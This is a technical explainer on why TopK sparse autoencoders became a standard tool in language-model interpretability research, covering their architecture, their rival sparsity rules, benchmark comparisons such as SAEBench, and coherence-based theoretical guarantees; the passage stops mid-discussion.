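# Why TopK sparse autoencoders became the standard without a theory to explain them

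## Sparse autoencoders and the TopK rule

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. SAEs are a tool for interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. At each layer, a language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, its activations. The SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text or the inside of a quotation.

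Every SAE needs a rule that keeps the number of active directions small. The TopK rule, one of the simplest, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. It spread from 2024 onwards, mainly because SAEs that used it rebuilt activations more accurately in experiments than SAEs that used the older penalty. Whether there is a deeper reason for it to work is much less settled.

### Why researchers decompose activations

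Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. It is a poor unit of explanation because we can't tell from its firing which of the four was in the input.

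The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot give each one its own neuron. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) starts from the same explanation. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Because nearly perpendicular directions overlap slightly, activity along one looks like faint activity along another, an effect called interference.

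Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three unit-length directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with positive value t, measuring the vector along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative numbers to zero then gives the exact values of all three features from a two-dimensional vector. But if all three features are equally active, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Superposition works only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

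Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained a toy network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition by itself. As Shi and colleagues point out, if two perpendicular feature directions are turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the feature directions don't overlap.

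All of this supposes that concepts are directions in the first place, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, an activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum,

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the direction of feature j and $a_j$ is the strength with which that feature is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong form, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, on which some are. The weak form has a good deal going for it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which simple linear classifiers isolate single vectors for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and in which interventions along those vectors reliably change the matching behaviour. The same work judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, the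 family to which nearly all current language models belong.

Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a standard counterexample to the idea that each feature is a single direction. An SAE's active values are never negative, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point on a circle around the origin, and none of the three would be the feature by itself. Nobody knows how much of a language model's activity has this curved form, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is.

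Where linearity does hold, it does little to limit how many features a layer can carry. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features linearly from reading them back linearly, and proves that a layer can do both while holding exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons.

If activations are sparse sums of this kind, finding the directions is an old problem called dictionary learning. The dictionary is the full set of directions, and each direction is called an atom. The sparse code of an input is the list of weights on the atoms, nearly all of them zero. Its support is the set of atoms with nonzero weights. The goal is to find a dictionary that gives every input in a large dataset an accurate sparse code.

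Computing a code is hard even when the dictionary is known. There are more unknown weights than numbers in the activation vector, so infinitely many codes would fit, and finding the sparsest is NP-hard in general. Classical methods run a new optimisation or greedy search for each input. An SAE replaces that search with one pass through a trained encoder, which is called amortised inference. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods but chose the encoder for two reasons. The first was that it scales, and they trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. The second was a worry that an iterative solver might find features that the language model, with its own fairly simple layers, cannot read. Shi and colleagues note that this second argument has not yet been tested empirically.

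### The encoder, the decoder and the two losses

In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the input is an activation vector x with d entries and the SAE has n hidden units, called latents, with n usually much larger than d. The encoder first computes one number per latent, the pre-activation:

$$p = W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}.$$

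A sparsity rule σ then turns the pre-activations into the sparse code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from it:

$$z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{pre}.$$

$W_{enc}$ is an n × d matrix, and $W_{dec}$ is a d × n matrix whose columns are the atoms, one for each latent. The vectors $b_{pre}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned offsets. The architectures below share this structure but differ in σ and the training loss.

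A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature belongs to the model under study. Researchers want to find out whether a given latent matches a feature. Shi and colleagues repeat a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, that training 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

The older design, the ReLU SAE, uses the rule $z_i = \max(p_i, 0)$, which clips negative pre-activations to zero. Clipping alone leaves too many latents active, so the loss has a second term:

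$$\mathcal{L}_{ReLU} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm, which here is the sum of the latent values, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher has to tune. Researchers would rather penalise L0, the number of nonzero latents, but it changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. They use the L1 norm instead because it has a slope everywhere it matters.

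Penalizing the sum of latent values instead of the number of active latents causes two problems. First, a latent with value 3.0 adds three times as much to the penalty as one with value 1.0, though each counts as one active latent, so training pushes active values below what accurate reconstruction calls for, an effect called shrinkage. Second, the penalty can fall without the latents becoming any sparser, because halving all the encoder's weights and offsets while doubling the length of every atom halves the penalty and leaves the output unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this rescaling by holding every atom at unit length.

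The TopK SAE drops the penalty. Its rule is

$$z_i = p_i \ \text{ if } p_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } p, \qquad z_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise},$$

and its loss is the reconstruction error alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TopK} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

The researcher picks k, and L0 equals k on every input. Makhzani and Frey introduced the rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014), a decade before it was used on language models. They designed it for small image datasets and used one matrix for the encoder and its transpose for the decoder. They observed that selecting the k latents is the only nonlinear step in the network. Gradients pass back only through the selected latents.

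Gao and colleagues let the two matrices differ and left out $b_{enc}$ because it didn't affect the final error. Their code also applies a ReLU to remove negative values, but the training curves with and without it were indistinguishable because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive. They kept the atoms at unit length, even though TopK has no penalty to exploit, because this slightly lowered the error.

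### JumpReLU, BatchTopK and their relatives

TopK compares latents with one another. The main alternative compares each latent with a fixed bar. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train SAEs with the JumpReLU rule

$$z_i = p_i \, H(p_i - \theta_i),$$

where H is the step function, equal to one for positive arguments and zero for negative ones, and $\theta_i$ is a positive threshold learned separately for each latent. A pre-activation above its threshold passes through unchanged. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

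$$\mathcal{L}_{Jump} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0.$$

This brings back the difficulty that the L1 norm was meant to avoid. On any single input, a small change to a threshold almost always leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, so training can use its gradient instead. If $\theta_i$ rises slightly, latent $i$ turns off on the few inputs whose pre-activation was just above the threshold. On each of those inputs, the sparsity penalty falls by λ and the reconstruction error changes by some amount, and the gradient combines these two effects. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate it from the inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold, using a stand-in derivative called a straight-through estimator.

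In a JumpReLU SAE, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The other weights are trained on reconstruction error alone, as in a TopK SAE, so the two designs are more similar than their formulas suggest. Gao and colleagues describe TopK without the encoder offset as a JumpReLU whose threshold is chosen for each input so that exactly k latents pass it.

BatchTopK sits between the two. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool the pre-activations of a whole training batch and keep the largest ones overall. For a batch of B inputs, with $p_{ij}$ the pre-activation of latent j on input i,

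$$z_{ij} = p_{ij} \ \text{ if } p_{ij} \text{ is among the } kB \text{ largest in the batch}, \qquad z_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

With BatchTopK, the average L0 is still k, but one input can use more latents than another. In runs on GPT-2 Small, the number ranged from a single latent on some tokens to more than 80 on others, with the marker that opens each text at the low end. This rule is awkward for interpreting a model because the code for one input depends on which other inputs share its batch. After training, BatchTopK therefore switches to a single threshold θ for all latents, estimated by averaging the smallest surviving value in each batch over many batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes this form as $z_{ij} = p_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[p_{ij} > \theta]$, where the pre-activations $p_{ij}$ have already gone through a ReLU. A BatchTopK SAE is thus trained with a ranking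 rule but used as a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold.

Comparisons also include two other designs. A Gated SAE uses one path to select which latents fire and another to set their values, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. A Matryoshka SAE keeps BatchTopK selection but trains nested portions of the dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own.

### One input under several rules

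A small example shows the differences. Suppose six atoms in six-dimensional space are orthonormal, meaning unit-length and mutually perpendicular. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder and the offsets are zero, so each pre-activation equals the amount of its atom in the input. Suppose the six pre-activations are 3.0, 2.5, 0.9, 0.4, −0.2 and −1.0.

| Rule | Latent values that survive | L0 | Squared error |
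|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no shift | 3.0, 2.5, 0.9, 0.4 | 4 | 1.04 |
| ReLU after subtracting 0.9 | 2.1, 1.6 | 2 | 3.63 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.5 | 2 | 2.01 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.0 | 3.0, 2.5 | 2 | 2.01 |

Plain ReLU leaves four latents active. A ReLU encoder can get down to two by using a negative $b_{enc}$ to lower every pre-activation by 0.9 before clipping. This sets the third and fourth latents to zero, but it also lowers the two that remain by 0.9 each. TopK and JumpReLU keep the same two latents without changing their values. The same latents are therefore active in the last three rows, and the whole gap between 2.01 and 3.63 comes from how strongly they fire. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a sketch of the same situation to explain why JumpReLU and TopK both improve on ReLU.

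TopK and JumpReLU can also keep different latents. Scaling the input down to 30% of its size reduces the two largest pre-activations to 0.9 and 0.75. TopK still keeps both, while JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.0 now keeps nothing. Under BatchTopK, the latents kept for an input depend on the other inputs in the batch. Suppose the original input shares a batch with one other, whose three largest pre-activations are 4.0, 3.5 and 2.8. With k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the four largest pre-activations across both inputs, which are 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.8. The original input ends up with one active latent and the other input with three.

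The example is simpler than a real SAE because its atoms are perpendicular. A real SAE has thousands more atoms than dimensions, so its atoms have to overlap. Each pre-activation then includes some interference from other active features, so the raw value of a surviving latent may not be the best one.

### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

Selection rules can leave some latents untrained. A latent that misses the top k contributes nothing to the output and receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so its weights don't change. Researchers call a latent that misses on every input a dead latent. Makhzani and Frey encountered this problem when training on handwritten digits. With a small k, a few hidden units became active for groups of images in the first passes through the data and continued to be selected for them, while other units never adjusted. To prevent this, they started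 with k = 100, so that every unit got some training, and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

At the scale of language models the waste can be enormous. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead when they took no countermeasures, and they cite an SAE from Anthropic with 34 million latents of which only 12 million were alive. They adopted two measures. One is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the same direction it writes. The other is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which gives dead latents a job. Training flags a latent as dead once it has gone about 10 million tokens without firing. On each input the main reconstruction leaves an error $e = x - \hat{x}$. The $k_{aux}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, then try to reconstruct that error. If $\hat{e}$ is their attempt,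 the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2,$$

with α typically 1/32. Dead latents thus receive a gradient that pulls them towards whatever the living ones are missing. The extra computation comes to about 10%, and with both measures in place only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million.

In principle, the TopK loss is reconstruction error alone, but in practice it usually includes this second term. Other designs handle dead latents differently. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the dead units of their ReLU SAE to match inputs it reconstructed badly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs with no auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues used similar resets in the ReLU and Gated SAEs they trained for comparison, which had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer.

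## How TopK became the standard choice

Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK rule to find out how much sparsity itself helps classification, not to interpret a network. Researchers had noticed that sparse representations helped, but their methods mixed special activation functions, sampling steps and several kinds of penalty, so the effect of sparsity was hard to isolate. Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder relied on the TopK rule alone. On handwritten digits and photographs of toys, its codes gave better classification than denoising autoencoders, dropout networks or restricted Boltzmann machines. It was also fast, since encoding an image took one matrix multiplication and a sort.

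They found that k changed what the units learned. On the digits, k = 100 produced small local fragments, while k = 40 produced longer strokes, which suited a simple classifier better. Classification also improved slightly when they kept somewhat more than k units at test time, an early sign that the best k may differ between training and use. The rule reached language models ten years later, by at least two independent routes.

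### A test on a board-game model

One route to TopK began with *Research Report*, a 2024 forum post on alternative ways to make SAEs sparse, which disputes the usual defence of the L1 penalty. Minimising the L1 norm provably finds the sparse solution in much simpler settings, but the post's author knew of no such proof for SAEs, where training must also learn the dictionary and the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. The author admitted to knowing little about sparse coding and allowed that a proof might exist.

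The experiments used OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on records of Othello games to predict legal moves. It makes a good test bed because linear classifiers can read from its activations whether a given square is empty, holds an allied piece or holds an enemy piece. The author could therefore count how many of 180 combinations of square and state had a latent that detected them on its own. A latent passed if its AUROC exceeded 0.9, which means roughly that it fired more strongly on a random board with the property than on a random board without it more than nine times in ten.

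The L1 penalty produced 29 good detectors, and training with no sparsity penalty produced one. Plain TopK with k = 85 produced 34, though about 15% of its latents were dead. A leaky version of TopK, which scales values outside the top k down to a small bound instead of zeroing them, produced the most, 45. A rule that chose the number of active latents for each input produced 43, and a smooth approximation to the L0 penalty produced 38.

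These numbers are weak evidence, and the author didn't consider them a strong case for replacing L1. The author typically trained batches of 8 to 16 SAEs per method, with settings picked by educated guess. Plain TopK beat L1 by only five detectors and lost to three other methods. The post is interesting because the author ran the experiments without knowing of the OpenAI work that soon made TopK popular. The author disliked L1 for its lack of theory but ended up recommending replacements with no more theory behind them, because they scored better.

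### The OpenAI comparison

OpenAI's work in June 2024 made TopK the standard choice. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. They took activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, three-quarters of the way through the network. They also took activations from five-sixths of the way through a series of increasingly large models, up to GPT-4 itself, that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They chose late layers hoping to find many features there, but stopped short of the end, where activations specialise in predicting the next token. The texts were short, at 64 tokens each.

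Their main comparison fixed the dictionary at 32,768 latents and measured how low each method could push reconstruction error at a given L0, a curve called the reconstruction-sparsity frontier. It compared TopK with the ReLU SAE, the Gated SAE and ProLU, which uses a threshold rule like JumpReLU's but is trained with different approximate gradients. TopK beat ReLU and both versions of ProLU, but was only comparable to Gated.

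Gao and colleagues tuned the baselines a fair amount. On GPT-2 small, they tried four learning rates and five penalty strengths for the ReLU SAE and trained it for eight epochs of 6.4 billion tokens each. They ran similar sweeps for the Gated and ProLU SAEs and trained those for six epochs. But the comparison lacked a strong alternative, the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 penalty, which had not yet appeared.

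TopK's advantage over ReLU in reconstruction error also grew with dictionary size at a fixed L0 of 128. With 131,072 latents, TopK did better than all the alternatives on downstream loss, which measures how much worse the language model predicts text when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. TopK's advantage was larger on this measure than on reconstruction error, which suggests that its remaining errors did less damage to the parts of the activation that the model uses. The GPT-4 runs also favoured TopK, though Gao and colleagues had less confidence in them.

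### Scaling laws and the 16-million-latent SAE

Much of the paper's influence probably came from its scale. Gao and colleagues showed that TopK SAEs improve predictably as they grow, in the way that language models do. Reconstruction error followed a power law in training compute, apart from the smallest SAEs. For SAEs trained until they stopped improving, they fitted a joint law in the number of latents n and the number of active latents k:

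$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\, k^{0.26}\, n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\, k^{-0.085}.$$

The constants come from SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations. The loss L is squared error, scaled so that always predicting the average activation gives a loss of 1.

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when k is larger because the exponent on n grows with k. Doubling n cuts the term by about 11% at k = 32 and by about 14% at k = 128. The second term doesn't depend on n. At k = 32 it is about 0.20, so if the fit held indefinitely, about a fifth of the variance would stay unexplained no matter how many latents the SAE had. Raising k to 128 would lower that floor only to about 0.18. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, and they suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that a sparse code can't capture efficiently. The law stops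 holding when k approaches the width of the activation vector, because reconstruction then becomes trivial.

Larger SAEs also needed more training tokens to converge. The number rose roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. Larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error at the same k, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly for these models.

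The largest run was an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations for 40 billion tokens. Compute ran short before it converged. One common measure of quality compares the damage from using the SAE's reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But zeroing the residual stream damages a language model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much training compute would produce a language model with the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstructions was equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

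### Other measures of quality

Gao and colleagues measured the quality of the latents as well as reconstruction, because they didn't treat reconstruction as the goal. An SAE with unlimited latents and k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly, without explaining anything, by giving each possible activation its own latent.

For one measure, Gao and colleagues used 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels for properties such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each dataset, they found the single latent whose pre-activation best predicted the label. TopK generally did better than ReLU, and both did much better than individual coordinates of the residual stream. As k rose, the scores improved and then got worse. Gao and colleagues call this measure quite noisy, and it rests on the assumption that a good SAE should have a latent for each of the properties they chose.

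Another measure used an automated method called Neuron to Graph, which explains each latent by short patterns of tokens with wildcards. A pattern has high recall if it covers most of the places where the latent fires, and high precision if the latent usually fires where the pattern matches. For TopK, recall was more than 1.5 times that of ReLU SAEs with the same number of latents and a similar L0, while precision was only slightly lower. So TopK latents fired less often in places that didn't fit their main pattern. But the method can only express simple patterns, so it can't explain a latent that represents an abstract concept with many different wordings.

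They also removed latents one at a time from SAEs on GPT-2 small and measured how many output tokens each removal affected. The effective share of the vocabulary affected was 10–14%, compared with 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream. The effects narrowed as k increased, but this trend reversed at k = 512, close to the activation vector's 768 dimensions. Larger k also made the token patterns worse at explaining latents, so the best k depended on the measure.

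Despite these results, Gao and colleagues reported that many randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic, meaning that a latent didn't always fire for the same recognisable meaning.

### The reasons they gave

The paper lists four benefits of TopK. One, lower error at a given L0, was measured. Another, being able to set L0 directly without tuning a penalty, follows from TopK's definition and makes experiments easier to run and compare.

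The other two benefits are explanations. One is that TopK avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes. Gao and colleagues checked this by re-optimising the values of active latents after training. The other is that setting weak activations to zero makes a latent's remaining activations more consistent in meaning, and the token-pattern results fit this. Neither explanation gives a reason to think the k largest pre-activations belong to the right features. Makhzani and Frey had proved roughly that kind of result for dictionaries whose atoms barely overlap, but the four benefits don't include it.

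Gao and colleagues also thought that TopK's central rule, using exactly k latents on every token, was likely suboptimal. They would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents per token.

### Anthropic's replication

Within the same month, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to reproduce the gains and reported the results in a set of informal research notes. TopK and Gated SAEs performed similarly, and both beat the L1 baseline by a wide margin on the reconstruction-sparsity frontier. The result is more convincing because the team had tuned the new methods less than its own standard SAE and hadn't implemented the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

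The team was wary because its earlier replacement for L1, a penalty based on the tanh function, had improved the frontier but made latents harder to interpret. This time it scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference between the methods. The scorers saw only the stronger activations, because the weak ones would have revealed the method. An automated test on 200 to 250 latents from each of four runs had a similar result. A TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as a standard SAE whose reconstruction was far worse.

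TopK produced more latents that fire very often. With k = 50, 261 latents fired on more than 1% of tokens, compared with 13 for a standard SAE with an L0 of 38 and 8 for a Gated SAE with an L0 of 37. At k = 20, the number was 54. With k = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than one token in ten, and most of these seemed uninterpretable. The team dealt with this by keeping k low, which TopK's better reconstruction made practical. It concluded that both new designs were strong alternatives with little downside. It also noted that a method could reduce error by fixing shrinkage without learning better directions, a possibility that none of these tests could rule out.

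### How widely researchers use TopK

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call TopK the most popular sparsity rule and describe their own design as a variant of "the standard TopK SAE". They give no count to support the claim about popularity, and the evidence from the large SAE collections is more mixed.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, covering four positions in each of 32 layers with two dictionary sizes at each. They trained with TopK at k = 50 after finding that it cut L0 from about 150 to 50 compared with L1, with equal or better reconstruction. As at Anthropic, interpretability didn't visibly change. GPT-4o's grades for 768 latents from the two kinds of SAE didn't differ significantly. The TopK dictionary also contained directions far more similar to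 those in the L1 dictionary than expected by chance.

After training, though, *Llama Scope* replaces TopK with a single threshold, set so that 50 latents fire on average, which turns each SAE into a JumpReLU SAE. It makes this change because TopK can turn off a latent merely for firing less strongly than others. Gao and colleagues had already tested such a swap and found that it worked as well as TopK when L0 stayed below the k used in training, but worse when L0 was higher.

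Google DeepMind trained its collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models with JumpReLU from the start. *Gemma Scope* (2024) justifies the choice by citing evidence that JumpReLU slightly improves the frontier. The successor collection for Gemma 3 appears to use JumpReLU too, since *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes a difficulty it finds in SAEs for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B to the jump in JumpReLU.

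| SAE collection | Language model | Rule in training | Rule in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | TopK | TopK |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | ReLU with L1 | ReLU |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK | JumpReLU |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU | JumpReLU |

The four collections are a small sample, all from 2024, but they make it hard to claim that TopK has displaced its rivals. It is the standard in the narrower sense that newer designs build on it or are compared with it. It is much clearer that use of the L1 penalty has declined than that any single method has replaced it. TopK's lead also looks larger if one counts the rule used in training, because both Llama Scope and BatchTopK switch to a threshold after training.

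### TopK against its relatives in SAEBench

Gao and colleagues had compared TopK mainly with older designs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison with newer ones in *SAEBench*. They trained over 200 SAEs with seven designs on one middle layer each from Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures. Dictionaries had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000.

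The TopK family kept its advantage in reconstruction. For L0 below 100, BatchTopK came first and TopK second, followed by JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (a ReLU SAE whose penalty changes during training) and plain ReLU. The order of the top three differs from the ranking *Gemma Scope* relied on, so the gap between TopK and JumpReLU may well depend on the training setup. For L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences became small, and only p-annealing and ReLU were clearly worse.

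Other measures gave a different winner. Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight, especially at L0 values between 40 and 200:

| Measure | What it tests | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, fails on cases that a more specific latent has taken over | Matryoshka |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent predicts a labelled concept | Matryoshka; ReLU at L0 above 200 |
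| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as its language | Matryoshka |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | Matryoshka |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | Matryoshka |

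Karvonen and colleagues put the margin at 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal, which is large compared with the differences in reconstruction. The sparse probing result is less impressive because all the designs scored within a narrow range on that test. Plain ReLU, the worst at reconstruction, had the best single-latent probing scores when it had 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. It was also comparable to the others at unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology without affecting other knowledge.

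Increasing the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores for all designs. For most of them, including TopK, it also worsened absorption and the removal of spurious correlations. Matryoshka's absorption worsened only slightly, and its removal of spurious correlations generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a large ordinary dictionary splits general concepts into many narrow ones, while the nested parts of a Matryoshka dictionary preserve the general ones.

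The Matryoshka SAEs also select latents with BatchTopK, but they add a nested training objective. Their lead is therefore better evidence that the objective matters than that ranking pre-activations is a mistake. It does count against using the frontier to choose between designs, because the Matryoshka SAEs would have looked worse by that measure.

The finding also has limits. Matryoshka's advantage on spurious correlations disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because a model that small only weakly represents concepts like professions. Several of the measures cover only a few labelled concepts, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether such benchmarks can be trusted.

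## What a theoretical justification would have to prove

Karvonen and colleagues found that the SAEs with the lowest reconstruction error weren't the ones that led on most other measures, so a theory of TopK has to begin by fixing what counts as success. The usual way is to suppose that activations really are sparse sums of feature directions. There is then a true dictionary and, for every input, a true sparse code, and an SAE succeeds if it finds them. Even on that assumption, the claim that TopK works could mean several things:

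1. Given the true dictionary, does one linear map followed by TopK pick out the features that are really active?
2. Is the true dictionary a minimum of the training loss?
3. Does gradient descent reach that minimum from an ordinary starting point?
4. Does TopK do better on these counts than a ReLU with an L1 penalty, or than JumpReLU?
5. Do real activations meet the assumptions behind the answers?

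A proof that TopK picks the right features would explain little about its rise if it also covered ReLU, or if it applied only to synthetic vectors unlike those language models produce. Researchers worked on several of these questions long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They made the most progress on the choice of features, which is also the part you can work through by hand.

### When the k largest are the right ones

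Take an input with exactly k active features and no noise,

$$x = \sum_{j \in S} a_j v_j,$$

where S is the support, every strength $a_j$ is positive and every atom $v_j$ has unit length. Let the encoder be the transpose of the dictionary, so that each pre-activation is the inner product $p_i = v_i \cdot x$. An atom has a cosine of 1 with itself, so

$$p_i = a_i + \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} a_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j) \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad p_i = \sum_{j \in S} a_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j) \ \text{ if } i \notin S.$$

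The sums are interference. Their size depends on the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, because no single term can exceed $\mu a_{max}$. A latent in the support receives interference from k − 1 other features, and a latent outside it from all k. In the worst case, all the interference pushes the wrong way:

$$p_i \ge a_{min} - (k-1)\,\mu\, a_{max} \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad p_i \le k\,\mu\, a_{max} \ \text{ if } i \notin S.$$

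TopK finds the support whenever the first bound is above the second, which rearranges to

$$\frac{a_{min}}{a_{max}} > (2k-1)\,\mu.$$

For example, with a coherence of 0.05 and four active features, the right-hand side is 0.35, so TopK can't fail if the weakest active feature is more than 35% as strong as the strongest.

Makhzani and Frey proved almost the same thing. Their condition, $k\mu \le a_{min}/(2a_{max})$, is slightly stricter because they count k interfering features for every latent. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to strengths of either sign, where the rule keeps the largest absolute values. It also added noise, which reduces the margin in proportion to the noise's largest correlation with any atom.

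### The numbers for GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues' main comparison on GPT-2 small had d = 768 dimensions and n = 32,768 latents. So many atoms can't all be nearly perpendicular in so few dimensions, and a short calculation shows how much they must overlap. Put all the cosines in an n × n table. As a matrix it has rank at most d and its diagonal adds up to n, which forces the squares of its entries to add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal accounts for n of that total. Spreading the rest over the other n(n − 1) entries gives an average squared cosine, and the largest cosine can't be smaller than that average allows:

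$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}} \approx 0.036.$$

This is the Welch bound. With the best coherence it permits, TopK's guarantee needs the following:

| Active features k | The weakest feature, relative to the strongest, must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 14 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 1.03 (impossible) |
| 32 | 2.25 (impossible) |

So the guarantee holds only up to k = 14, even if all features are equally strong and the dictionary is as good as geometry allows. In practice k = 32 is an ordinary setting, and *Llama Scope* used 50. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and the same number of atoms would raise the limit to k = 34. But the largest cosine between atoms in an actual dictionary will usually be well above the Welch bound. If the atoms point in random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest of the half-billion pairwise cosines is about 0.21, and the guarantee holds only up to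 k = 2.

Learning the encoder separately from the decoder, as modern SAEs do, does little to prevent latents from responding to each other's atoms. The matrix $W_{enc}W_{dec}$, which holds every latent's response to every atom, also has rank at most d. If each latent responds to its own atom with strength 1, the same calculation gives a root-mean-square response to other atoms of at least 0.036.

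Xu and colleagues give a second guarantee based on the restricted isometry property, which limits how far any combination of up to k atoms can stretch or shrink. They call it the stronger of the two because the number of dimensions it needs grows more slowly with k. At these sizes, however, it is weaker, because two atoms with a cosine of 0.036 already stretch some combinations by 3.6% in squared length, enough to break the guarantee at k = 3.

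None of this is a special defect of TopK. As Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, set out, the standard coherence guarantee for slower methods that search for a code on each input is

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

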